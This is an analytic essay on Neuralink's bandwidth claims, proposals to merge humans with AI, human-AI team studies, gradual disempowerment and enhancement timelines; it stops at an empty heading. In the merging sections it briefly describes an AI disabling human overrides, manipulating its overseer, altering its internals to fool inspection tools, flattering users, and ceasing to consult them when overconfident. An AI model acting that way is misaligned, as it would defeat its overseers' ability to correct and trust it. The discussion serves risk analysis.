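Musk's argument for Neuralink depends heavily on bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. He told an interviewer in 2018 that people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that a fast enough link would let them live in symbiosis with AI. On 30 October 2026 he wrote that within a few years output through the implant would vastly exceed the fastest speech or typing.

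Bostrom had already replied in *Superintelligence* that sending the brain more data would do little good unless someone also improved the parts that interpret it. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain is devoted to making sense of them. His argument is convincing about input, but Musk was complaining mainly about output.

Zheng and Meister also estimate that human output runs at about 10 bits per second in almost every kind of behaviour. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, speech at 160 words a minute carries about 13 bits per second, and Neuralink's 75 words a minute about 6.

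Zheng and Meister use a Rubik's cube contest to answer a possible defence of Musk, that these figures only show how slow fingers and mouths are. Players study a scrambled cube and then solve it blindfolded. In one record attempt, the player studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has around 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the player took in 65 / 5.5, or about 11.8, bits per second while hardly moving. Players also tend to spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, which suggests that their hands aren't the main thing slowing them down.

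The figure of 10 bits per second is very rough. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It also lists an estimate of 39 for speech, three times their other figure for speech, because the result depends on how much of each sentence a listener could have guessed. Bits also don't measure the thought behind a choice. A mathematician may work for a month to find out whether a statement is true, and the answer still counts as one bit.

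*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Jiang nevertheless expects diminishing returns from adding electrodes. More electrodes will reduce errors and let software guess the next word sooner, but the user will still have to decide which words to send. A word may be active in the brain because the person is reading it, or has considered saying it and decided not to. A device that immediately sent every active word would be very fast, but much of its output would not be what the person meant to say.

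Musk's argument is probably strongest for things that are slow to put into words, such as a face or the layout of a room. Someone who could send a mental picture directly might save several minutes of description. But people tend to overestimate how detailed their mental pictures are. Zheng and Meister suggest testing this by asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the table. A decoder that turned such a picture into a sharp image would have to invent most of the detail.

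Even if the true limit is 50 bits per second, a perfect output channel would be only five times as fast as a good typist. That would be a real improvement, but it would still be far slower than a computer.

### What a faster channel would do for a writer

Suppose someone takes ten hours to write a 3,000-word report. They spend four hours reading, four working out what to say, one checking the draft and one typing at 50 words a minute.

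If typing at 50 words a minute takes one hour of a ten-hour writing job, an output channel ten times as fast would save 54 minutes, or 9% of the total. The writer would have to compose 500 words a minute to keep up, about twice as fast as most people read. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast channel would make the whole job only 1.11 times as fast (1/0.9). Dictation at 150 words a minute would save 40 of those 54 minutes without surgery.

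Neuralink's present speech system would save the writer no time overall. At 75 words a minute, it would save 20 minutes of typing, but it would get about 174 words wrong, and correcting them at seven seconds each would take about 20 minutes.

Now suppose the writer is paralysed and spells out five words a minute with an eye tracker. Entering the text takes ten hours, and the whole report takes 19. The same implant would cut the ten hours to 40 minutes plus corrections, so the report would take a little over half as long. The implant could let this writer go back to work, even though it would be no use to the healthy one.

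A faster way to learn would save more time, since reading takes four times as long as typing. If an implant let the writer absorb the same material ten times as fast, the report would take 6.4 hours. But the eye already delivers text far faster than anyone can understand it, so the implant would have to help the writer understand faster. Jiang argues that nobody could simply upload a physical skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the player's hands, muscles and corrections learned through practice. He leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts into memory.

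AI agents reduce the need for bandwidth further. El Español reports that in October Neuralink's engineers let a participant start an agent based on Grok, the model from Musk's AI company, without using his hands or voice. This is a great convenience for him, but a healthy person could type a 50-word instruction to the same agent in a minute, and would then spend longer deciding whether to trust the result.

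## Whether joining people to AI would keep them in control

Musk and Altman want faster links to the brain because, they have both argued, joining people closely enough to AI might keep them from losing control of the future, as they may if they stay separate from it. Whether they are right depends mostly on whether the human or the AI would make the decisions once the two were joined.

### The argument for merging

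In a 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk argued that AI will have trouble making people happy because they tell it so little, just as people have trouble making a plant happy. If people could put out information much faster, he said, "we could better align collective human will with AI", though he wouldn't claim this was a panacea.

He also suggests why a superintelligence would have a use for people. In his view, people use the cortex, the more intelligent part of the brain, mostly to satisfy hunger, lust and other drives that come from the limbic system, an older and simpler set of structures. He sees phones and computers as a third layer that already serves the other two. AI could join that layer, with people as its "source of will". Axios' *Elon Musk* also quotes him on a political aim, a "democratization of intelligence" that would stop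 governments and large corporations from monopolising it.

In his 2017 essay, Altman wrote that people can either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or work out how to merge successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to a larger program. He wanted "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being.

Together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

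1. AI will become far more capable than any unaided person.
2. A close enough link would let people use its abilities as if they were their own.
3. The combined agent would keep the person's goals.
4. So AI would not displace people, because the most capable agents would be partly human.

The conclusion also requires that a person joined to an AI can compete with an AI working alone. Otherwise someone will build the AI that works alone, and people joined to AIs will lose to it.

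Musk himself no longer sounds confident that people would stay in control. When The Economist asked him in July 2026 whether humans would still be in charge of AI in ten years, he said "I think it is unlikely", according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*. In another interview, broadcast in October, he said chimpanzees could never give people orders, and people may find it just as hard to command AI. The Chinese site 凤凰网 reports that he hoped a curious, truth-seeking AI would want humanity to continue, which is a hope about the AI's character and doesn't involve implants.

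His pessimism may be about timing. In 2024 he said the cyborg future was 10 to 15 years away, or 2034 to 2039. He now expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence around 2031, three to eight years before people would be linked to it.

Some supporters of augmentation make the milder claim that if people improve gradually along with AI, no machine will ever be vastly smarter than the people around it. They expect that society would still argue about who gets the technology, but the same governments and companies would stay in charge. This assumes that people's gains would keep up with AI's. It also assumes, perhaps more mistakenly, that governments and companies would still need people.

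### What "merging" could mean

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for a clear account of how merging with AI would work and found none. The closest was a 2017 essay by the blogger Tim Urban. Musk told Urban that the AI layer would feel like part of the user: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." But that feeling wouldn't show who was in control, because people who fall for a skilled manipulator also think the decision was theirs.

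niplav sketches some more definite versions, each of which has a weakness:

| Version | What the person does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Faster tool | Gives the usual instructions and corrections, only sooner | An AI that is unsafe with a keyboard is still unsafe |
| Judge | Signals how desirable each proposed outcome is, and the AI pursues the favourites | The AI can gain by influencing the judge |
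| Planner | Makes the long-term plans and leaves the short-term ones to AI | The person may be too slow, or may not understand the AI's concepts |
| Override | Replaces the AI's chosen action when it looks wrong | An AI with other goals has a reason to disable the override |

niplav argues that most proposals amount to the first version. A person at a keyboard can already do everything that a supervisor with an implant could do, just more slowly. If the link makes the supervisor twice as effective and the AI then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. Speed could still matter if it let a supervisor follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and stop a bad plan before the AI carried it out. After collecting the arguments, niplav thought brain-interface research about one and a half times as valuable for alignment as before, but still a worse bet than interpretability, the study of what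 goes on inside AI systems.

### Whether the human part would count

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis thinks merging people with computers would be pointless. As Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy summarise his argument in their 2015 survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk, a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of the hybrid would be insignificant, and the result would hardly differ from a pure AGI. They find much the same view in Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers but thinks it would let people keep pace for only a couple more decades.

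If the computer matches the brain's processing power on the day they are linked and then doubles its power every two years, the brain will do only about 0.1% of the processing after 20 years.

However, a small share of the processing can still control the rest. A thermostat uses almost no energy, yet it controls when the boiler runs. Musk's remarks about the limbic system make a similar point, since this simple part of the brain can direct the much cleverer cortex. But a boiler has no aims, and the limbic system and cortex evolved together in the same bodies. An AI company would train its system separately from the person it was joined to, and might accidentally give it quite different goals. niplav objects that the parts of a brain do not relate to each other as a person would to a smarter AI with different goals.

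The third premise therefore depends on alignment. If the AI's goals match its user's, it will pursue them with or without the implant. If its goals differ, it has a reason to get rid of anyone who can interfere with them. In both cases the link has little effect on whose goals prevail. It could help with an AI that means well but doesn't know what people want, which is the situation Musk describes with his plant.

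Sotala and Harri Valpola have suggested a different kind of merger. Engineers would build an extension that works the way the brain does, and the brain would gradually grow into it. The person might stay roughly human and keep their values, because they would never connect to an alien mind. But the engineers would need the same knowledge of how the brain learns that makes emulation research risky.

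Competition might also change the values of people who merged successfully. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human minds evolved for a world very unlike a digital one, so the only way to keep up with AGIs would be to become something very different from a human. Bostrom has speculated that people might hand over one skill after another to external modules that feel nothing, because anyone who refused would fall behind, and that they might end up experiencing nothing themselves.

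### Giving AI access to the brain

An AI that could write to the brain might take control of its user. People are used to resisting manipulation in speech and writing, but the brain has no comparable defence against signals sent straight to its neurons. niplav thinks even a link restricted to a few bits and a few regions might not be safe, because the brain is not neatly divided. Present implants can write so little that the danger is remote, but it will grow as links get closer to what Musk wants.

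A device that only reads the brain avoids this problem, although it would help the AI learn about human psychology faster. The AI could still manipulate its supervisor through the screen. niplav imagines an AI that understands the tools people use to inspect it and changes its own workings so that the tools appear to show it suffering from a lack of freedom.

Some supporters of merging reply that the link should be reversible and need no surgery. A person might wear a cap for a few hours of difficult work and then take it off. This version of the proposal is the most attractive because wearers could check in the evening whether they still agreed with their morning decisions, and their friends could tell them if they had changed. However, signals recorded through the scalp are still very poor, and being able to remove the device protects wearers only if they still want to take it off.

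As evidence that the merge has begun, Altman wrote that phones "control us and tell us what to do when", that social media feeds determine how people feel, and that he had a very hard time resisting the algorithms. If these are early examples of merging, then merging has so far given people less control over their lives, even though anyone can put down a phone.

### Whether the person would survive

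Even if the combined agent kept human goals and won every competition, it might not be the person who agreed to the procedure. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises this doubt in *Artificial You* (2019). She also points out that nobody knows whether computer chips can be conscious. If they can't, someone who replaced their brain with chips piece by piece would slowly stop having experiences, perhaps while behaving exactly as before.

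Her other doubt is about identity. Many people who like the idea of merging think of a person as a pattern of information, like a program that can move between computers. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain without harming her and runs a copy. Two beings now have her pattern. They can't both be her, and the original has the better claim. So having the same pattern isn't enough to make someone the same person.

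A defender could add that the change must be gradual and continuous, which would rule out the copy. But enhancement changes the pattern too, and Schneider points out that nobody knows how much change a person can survive. The defender could answer that people change enormously between five and fifty, yet nobody thinks the child has died.

That is a good answer for modest enhancements, and her doubts hardly apply to a cap or a speech implant. But a modest link leaves most of the thinking to a slow brain, which by Amdahl's law limits how fast the person and the AI can think together. To keep up with superintelligence, people would have to replace or outgrow most of the brain, and nobody could then be sure that the original people had survived.

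The philosopher Émile Torres rejects merging with AI as an ideal. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, notes that in 2016 Altman called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. Torres argues that uploaded minds would be a new species that had no bodies, never aged, and could swap memories and personality traits until it was unclear where one individual ended and the next began. On this view, merging would not save humanity from being replaced, because the merged minds would replace it.

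Torres also argues that technology billionaires would never let the masses join them in merging with AI. This is too confident, since companies usually try to sell their products to as many people as they can. Torres makes a better point by asking who would own the computers, because uploaded people would exist only as long as the owner kept the machines running. These criticisms apply much more to uploading than to Musk's implants, which let people keep their bodies.

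The technology newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that people will hardly keep their "collective grasp on the world" without new technologies, including a faster fusion of man and machine. If that is right, it is a reason to hope that merging works, but it doesn't show that a merged person would stay in charge or could compete.

### How well people and AI work together

Optimism that people joined to AI could compete usually comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than either chess skill or computing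 power.

Human partners probably remained useful to chess programs for ten or fifteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. The programs then became so strong that a human could rarely improve on their moves. Correspondence chess still allows players to use computers, and nearly every game in its recent world championship finals has been a draw.

In a 2024 meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for the same pattern in 106 other experiments. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. The researchers expressed each difference as an effect size, *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

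| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI helped people considerably, but on average the team did worse than its better member would have done alone. An effect of −0.23 is equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to the 41st. Teams did worst at making decisions. They showed a small gain at creating things, such as text, but it may have been due to chance.

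The last two rows matter most for merging. Adding a person improved the results when the person was better than the AI and made them worse when the AI was better. As AI improves, more tasks will move from the third row to the fourth.

Ethan Goh and colleagues ran two experiments in which doctors using GPT-4 did not measurably outperform GPT-4 alone. In the first, from 2024, doctors scored 74% on diagnostic cases with their usual resources and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 helped more in the second, from 2025, in which 92 doctors had to decide how to treat patients. It raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone.

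Members of the public did much worse. In a 2026 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever method they normally would. Many of those who consulted a model gave it too little information or failed to pick out the right suggestion from its answer.

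A 2025 experiment at Procter & Gamble is more encouraging. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 employees to develop product ideas, and found that one person with AI did about as well as two people without it. But the study didn't compare people using AI with AI working alone, and AI's ability to take the place of a colleague isn't obviously good for human workers.

A brain implant might prevent some of these failures, for example by supplying details that a patient forgot to type. It would do less for a doctor who rejects good advice, because the doctor's problem is knowing when to trust the AI. A person working with an AI could avoid doing worse than the AI alone by always accepting its answer, but that would mean giving up control of the answer.

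Most of these experiments used systems from 2024 or earlier and gave people little training, so better teams are surely possible. The experiments also set the goal in advance, so none of them tests Musk's claim that people would supply the goals. An AI could do all the skilled work and still serve people if it knew what they wanted and cared about it.

### Teaching AI from brain data

The philosopher Robert Long has explored a more limited use of brain interfaces, recording people's brains to teach AI about them. He treats this as separate from both enhancing people and merging them with machines. The device would only have to read brain activity, and Long thinks existing non-surgical equipment might be enough to begin. Most of the ideas came from his conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

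One idea is to have an AI imitate a person's brain activity as well as their words, which is close to the training on brain recordings that Mineault and colleagues suggest. A second is to use the brain's reactions as feedback. Developers often train AI by asking people which answers they prefer, and a brain recording might also show that a person found an answer funny but slightly disgusting. The third and most ambitious idea is value learning, in which the AI works out what people value from their brain data, words and behaviour.

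All this requires a way to tell what the signals mean. Researchers would have to show volunteers things the volunteers found funny or disgusting, then match the recordings to what they reported. Some of the most relevant regions lie deep in the brain, where sensors outside the skull pick up very little. The recordings would also have to outperform simpler methods. Volunteers who answer a yes-or-no question every ten seconds for half an hour provide at most 180 bits. Volunteers who give ratings from one to ten instead can provide almost 600, without new equipment. Long also mentions facial expressions, pupil size and heart rate, and says the researchers he asked knew of no safety work that used even these.

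Better brain data would still leave several problems. People want things that they wish they didn't want, and a brain recording may show the craving more clearly than the wish to be rid of it. There may be no single place in the brain that stores a person's values. Different people also want different things, and brain data wouldn't show whose wishes should prevail. An AI could learn exactly what people value and still not care about it, as a fraudster can understand his victims without caring about them. If developers reward an AI for producing signs of approval in the brain, it may learn to flatter people, since flattery produces the same signs.

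Too much confidence in the data could even make an AI harder to correct. Suppose an AI trying to help its user estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 2. If it asks first, the user will veto a bad plan, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than going ahead without asking.

Now suppose brain data makes the AI 99% sure that the plan is good. It expects 9.8 from going ahead and 9.9 from asking, so asking adds only 0.1, which a short delay could outweigh. This is fine if the AI really is right 99% of the time, but if it has misread the data, it will stop asking when the user most needs to be asked. Brain recordings may well be worth studying, but developers would also need a way to keep the AI open to correction when it is confident.

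### Losing influence gradually

People could lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, leave or refuse to obey.

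If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions can manage without people and have less reason to look after them. This can happen without any AI rebelling or anyone choosing the outcome. A manager replaces a department with AI because a competitor already has. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies pays more attention to those companies than to its citizens. The companies can then lobby for laws that suit them, while AI systems produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. Each loss of influence leaves people less able to resist the next.

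One objection is that people could stop working and still be in charge. Shareholders control companies that they couldn't run, and retired people vote. Aligned AI systems could also represent people's interests better than most people do themselves now. But shareholders and pensioners depend on a state to enforce their rights, and the state still needs the people who work for it. People might keep their rights once their work was no longer needed, but there is little precedent for that.

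Even if gradual augmentation left existing power structures in place, people could still lose control. Parliaments and companies might all survive while the people in them had less influence every year.

Enhancement could slow the process by keeping people useful for longer. Suppose AI's output per dollar doubles every *T* years, and an enhancement makes a worker *m* times as productive. AI then becomes the cheaper choice later than it otherwise would, by

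*T* × log₂(*m*) years.

If *T* is one year, an enhancement that doubles productivity gives the worker one more year, and one that multiplies it by ten gives a little over three. A single enhancement can only delay the change, so people would need further enhancements as fast as AI improved to stay employable.

The delay would help most if people used it to protect their influence in ways that don't depend on their being useful, such as laws about who owns AI and who must approve its decisions. Enhanced citizens might understand these questions better and organise sooner.

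Pressure to compete could also make enhancement another way of losing control. Bloomberg reports that entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains to take advantage of AI. An employee who has to accept an implant to keep a job has lost some say over their life. If the employer pays for output, the employees who earn most may be those who approve the AI's suggestions without checking them.

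## Whether enhancement could arrive before superintelligent AI

Enhancement can help people keep control of AI only if it arrives while they still have control. Children with strong genetic enhancement could hardly start work as researchers before the 2050s. Yet some prominent forecasters now expect AI systems to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. If those forecasters are right, enhancement will come far too late unless governments hold AI back for decades.

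### How long enhancement would take

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher and blogger, has made one of the few explicit estimates. He imagines laboratories mass-producing very intelligent people by editing and selecting among millions of embryos and bringing the chosen ones to term in artificial wombs. He guesses each child would cost about $100,000, roughly today's price for fertility treatment and surrogacy. At that price, a trillion dollars a year, about what companies spend on data centres, would pay for 10 million children a year.

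He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years. As far as he knows, nobody has kept any animal embryo alive in an artificial womb from fertilisation to birth. He also thinks biology is inherently slower than AI research. An AI company can release a new model within hours or days, while a medical discovery takes years or decades to reach most patients, partly because regulators demand much more evidence. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up and more years to solve anything important, so he estimates 40 to 50 years in total.

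Part of that time is for reaching an enormous scale. A programme that wanted a few thousand researchers could use ordinary pregnancies instead of artificial wombs. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one commenter suggests that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly reach strong genetic enhancement in 5 to 10 years. The children would then need time to grow up, and the commenter expects few parents to use the technology at first. Another participant guesses about 50 years in all, because one lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried for gains of even 20 or 30 points.

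| Estimate | Development | Growing up | First adults, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded programme | 5–10 years | 20 years | 2051–2056 |
| Millidge's industrial programme | 15–30 years | at least 20 years | 2061–2076 |
| Lightly modified generation first | about 50 years for both | | about 2076 |

All three are informal guesses, as the last commenter says. But even under the most optimistic one, there would be no enhanced adults before 2051.

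Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen agrees, and says he would probably drop his work on genetics to join an adult programme the size of the Manhattan Project. Without such a programme, he expects adult methods to take decades too. Billions of living people already provide evidence about which genetic variants are associated with intelligence, but there is no comparable evidence for a new implant or brain drug. Researchers would have to treat a volunteer and wait perhaps a year for a single result, which practice at the tests might have inflated. They would then spend months or years developing the next version. He seems right about implants at least, since none has yet made a healthy person think faster.

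### How soon AI could overtake people

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recently investigated how much Anthropic's own AI systems were speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

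The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down much. They define it roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to do all white-collar work, better than top experts at virtually every task. Neither milestone is quite superintelligence, but in one simple model they cite, superintelligence is about a year away if AI can keep improving itself through better software alone.

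These forecasts have moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) found little reason to revise the group's views. At that time, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's report implied. Since one report could differ this much from the group's forecasts, progress could also turn out to be slower than the group expects.

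In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He finds METR's result unsurprising, but METR left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions, so outsiders cannot check them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts of fast AI progress rely too heavily on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks with clear answers. According to OpenAI's internal data, the length of real research tasks that its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. Naam had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right.

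The slower forecasts include those from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. But the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
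|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would choose AI over the best human researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

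Different definitions explain little of this gap. Beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as demanding as the institute's definition, yet Lifland and colleagues think it could happen more than twenty years sooner.

### What a late payoff is worth

Suppose a programme would produce its first enhanced researchers in 2050. If superintelligence arrives before then, the programme does nothing to reduce the danger. If superintelligence arrives later, suppose the programme has a 50% chance of working, and that success would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. Let *p* be the probability that superintelligence arrives after 2050. The programme then lowers the total risk by

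*p* × 0.5 × 10 = 5*p* percentage points.

| Chance that superintelligence comes after 2050 | Reduction in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 |
| 8% | 0.4 |
| 29% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 |

The second and third rows correspond to a steady 10% and 5% chance each year that superintelligence arrives. Someone who mostly trusts the November forecasts might choose the first row. Two people who disagree only about the date can therefore reach estimates of the programme's worth that differ by a factor of 25.

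Even the tenth of a percentage point in the first row amounts to eight million lives out of eight billion. But the same money could be spent on AI safety now. If that would lower the risk by half a percentage point no matter when superintelligence arrived, the enhancement programme would be the better choice only if *p* were above 10%.

### Benson-Tilsen's replies

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but thinks people are too confident that it will. In his view, present systems owe most of their skills to copying what people have written, need far more examples than people do to learn something, and are poor at coming up with good new concepts. He also doubts that AI will speed up the most important research much, because writing code was never what held that research back.

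METR's report is evidence against the last point. If AI really accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of progress, it must be helping with more than the easy parts. However, faster progress with the current approach wouldn't show that the approach leads to AGI, so the report doesn't refute his first argument.

His second reply is that work on human intelligence amplification is neglected. He asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the 3rd working to speed up amplification. The first people in a small field can often do unusually useful work. A field may also be small because most people correctly judged that its results would come too late, but he thinks even a correct judgement of this kind keeps too many people away.

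He also suggests that enhancement would weaken the case for building AGI, since people justify AGI largely by the abundance it would bring, and smarter humans might provide much of that abundance. He doesn't expect this effect to be very large, because many developers want money or status.

His fourth reply is to "play to your outs", a card player's term meaning that a losing player should play as though the few cards that could still win the game will turn up. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is so hard that humanity has very little chance if AGI comes within five years, and that more effort should therefore go into futures where AGI comes later. This is persuasive only if alignment is that hard. For someone who thinks a few more years of good work could solve it, effort matters most in the near future.

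To show that distant benefits still count, he compares a world that becomes safe in 40 years with one that takes 50. The faster world escapes disaster if AGI would have arrived between those two dates. With a constant 5% chance of AGI each year, the probability of that is

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 5.2%.

With a constant 10% chance each year, it is about 1%. The calculation assumes that AGI is always fatal if it arrives before the world becomes safe, and that success on the chosen date is certain.

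A constant yearly chance also fits current forecasts badly, because they concentrate on the next few years. Suppose someone is 80% sure that AGI will come within ten years, but thinks that if present methods fail, the chance will fall to 3% a year. The probability that AGI arrives between years 40 and 50 is then

0.20 × (0.97³⁰ − 0.97⁴⁰) = 2.1%.

This is twice the figure for a constant 10%, although that forecast gives only a 65% chance of AGI within ten years. The value of enhancement therefore depends heavily on how long AGI would take to arrive if the present boom ended without producing it.

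### What AI could speed up

AI might also make enhancement possible sooner. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and trained as a biologist, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. Yudkowsky and Soares also write in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI aimed narrowly at biotechnology might help with enhancement.

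AI would clearly help with some steps. It could help find the right genetic variants and design gene-editing tools, choose which chemicals to try when growing eggs from stem cells, and run laboratory robots day and night. It would have less effect on experiments that have to wait for cells to mature, and none on the nine months of pregnancy. It also couldn't make a child grow up much faster. Millidge notes that most historical geniuses began their major work in their twenties, and expects even very gifted children to start only a few years earlier.

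If AI made the development work ten times faster, Millidge's slowest estimate, with 30 years of development and 20 of growing up, would fall from 50 years to 23. The commenter's estimate, with 10 years of development, would fall from 30 years to 21. In both cases nearly all the remaining time is childhood, which computers can't shorten.

Long-term safety trials are just as hard to shorten. A harm that appears at age 40 takes 40 years to observe, although doctors could detect some problems much earlier. If a regulator required a lightly modified generation to reach adulthood before allowing larger changes in the next, the two generations' childhoods alone would take 40 years. Benson-Tilsen thinks genetic enhancement needs little testing of this kind because people already carry the variants it would use, but nobody has carried the combination needed for a very large gain.

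The two timelines are also linked, because an AI that could do 30 years of biology in three might already be close to AGI. If so, general-purpose AI would shorten the wait for enhancement while also reducing the time left before superintelligent AI. Specialised biology programs might avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether they could speed up the work nearly as much.

### Which should come first

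Differential technological development rests on the idea that people may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive even if they can't prevent any of them. If the ability to manufacture a new vaccine within weeks arrives before the ability to design a dangerous virus cheaply, the two technologies together do much less harm than they would in the opposite order.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom applied this to cognitive enhancement. He distinguished dangers that build up over time, such as the yearly chance of an asteroid strike, from the danger of passing through a particular transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. The danger of a transition depends mostly on how well people have prepared by the time it happens. Smarter people might reach the transition sooner, but they would also prepare for it faster. Bostrom thought enhancement would probably reduce the risk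 overall, because controlling a superintelligence takes foresight, while people can build one partly by trial and error.

Suppose superintelligence would otherwise be 40 years away, and enhanced people arrive in 15 years and double the speed of safety work. If they also bring superintelligence forward to year 30, humanity gets 15 years of safety work at the ordinary speed and 15 at double speed, equivalent to 45 ordinary years, which is better than 40. If they bring it forward to year 25, humanity gets the equivalent of only 35 years and is worse off. Enhancement therefore helps only if smarter people would speed up safety work more than AI development.

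Bostrom's argument has less force if enhanced people cannot arrive first, but the prospect of enhancement could still do harm earlier. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that AI developers might hurry because they feared that enhanced people would overtake them or stop their work. Suppose this raised the risk by a tenth of a percentage point whenever superintelligence came before 2050. The programme in the earlier example would then be worth

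5*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) percentage points,

which is zero when *p* is about 2%. No AI company seems to be losing sleep over embryo selection, so the present cost is probably close to nothing. A government's crash programme could change that.

### Why the plan needs a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement cannot work while AI development continues. Suppose doctors used medical technology developed with present AI systems to make some researchers much smarter than Einstein. Those researchers would still have to work out how to build a superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted, while AI companies would only have to build one that worked. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the researchers could win that race in six years. Their plan is for many such researchers to work on the problem for years or decades after governments have shut down the AI companies.

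They say they are very uncertain whether even this would succeed, and recommend investing in several routes that don't involve AI. They also invite people who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway and settle the argument about enhancement after the immediate danger has passed.

The case for halting AI for decades so that enhanced researchers can solve alignment depends on alignment being much harder than building AI. If ordinary researchers could solve it in a few years, neither the halt nor the enhanced researchers would be necessary. It is hard to see how genetic enhancement could make a decisive difference if AI development continues at its present speed.

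A halt would also need a long-term plan, and Benson-Tilsen compares a halt without one to bailing water out of a boat without mending the hull. Regulators could detect enormous training runs by the electricity and chips they use, but would struggle to find theorists working on ordinary computers. The theorists' discoveries would make the halt harder to maintain each year. He thinks that if humanity has one long-term solution, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer.

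The two policies therefore support each other. In the earlier example, if a halt raised *p* from 2% to 40%, the same enhancement programme would become twenty times as valuable. The halt would be more valuable too, because people could use the time for enhancement as well as for more of the same research.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, also prefers a pause combined with enhancement. Asked what he would do without a pause, he suggested that good strategic advice from AI systems could help a lot because humans are so bad at strategy, though he recognised that people would need a way to know when to trust it. Like the plan of Yudkowsky and Soares, his fallback gives enhancement no important role if the AI race continues.

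### The pauses and limits of late 2026

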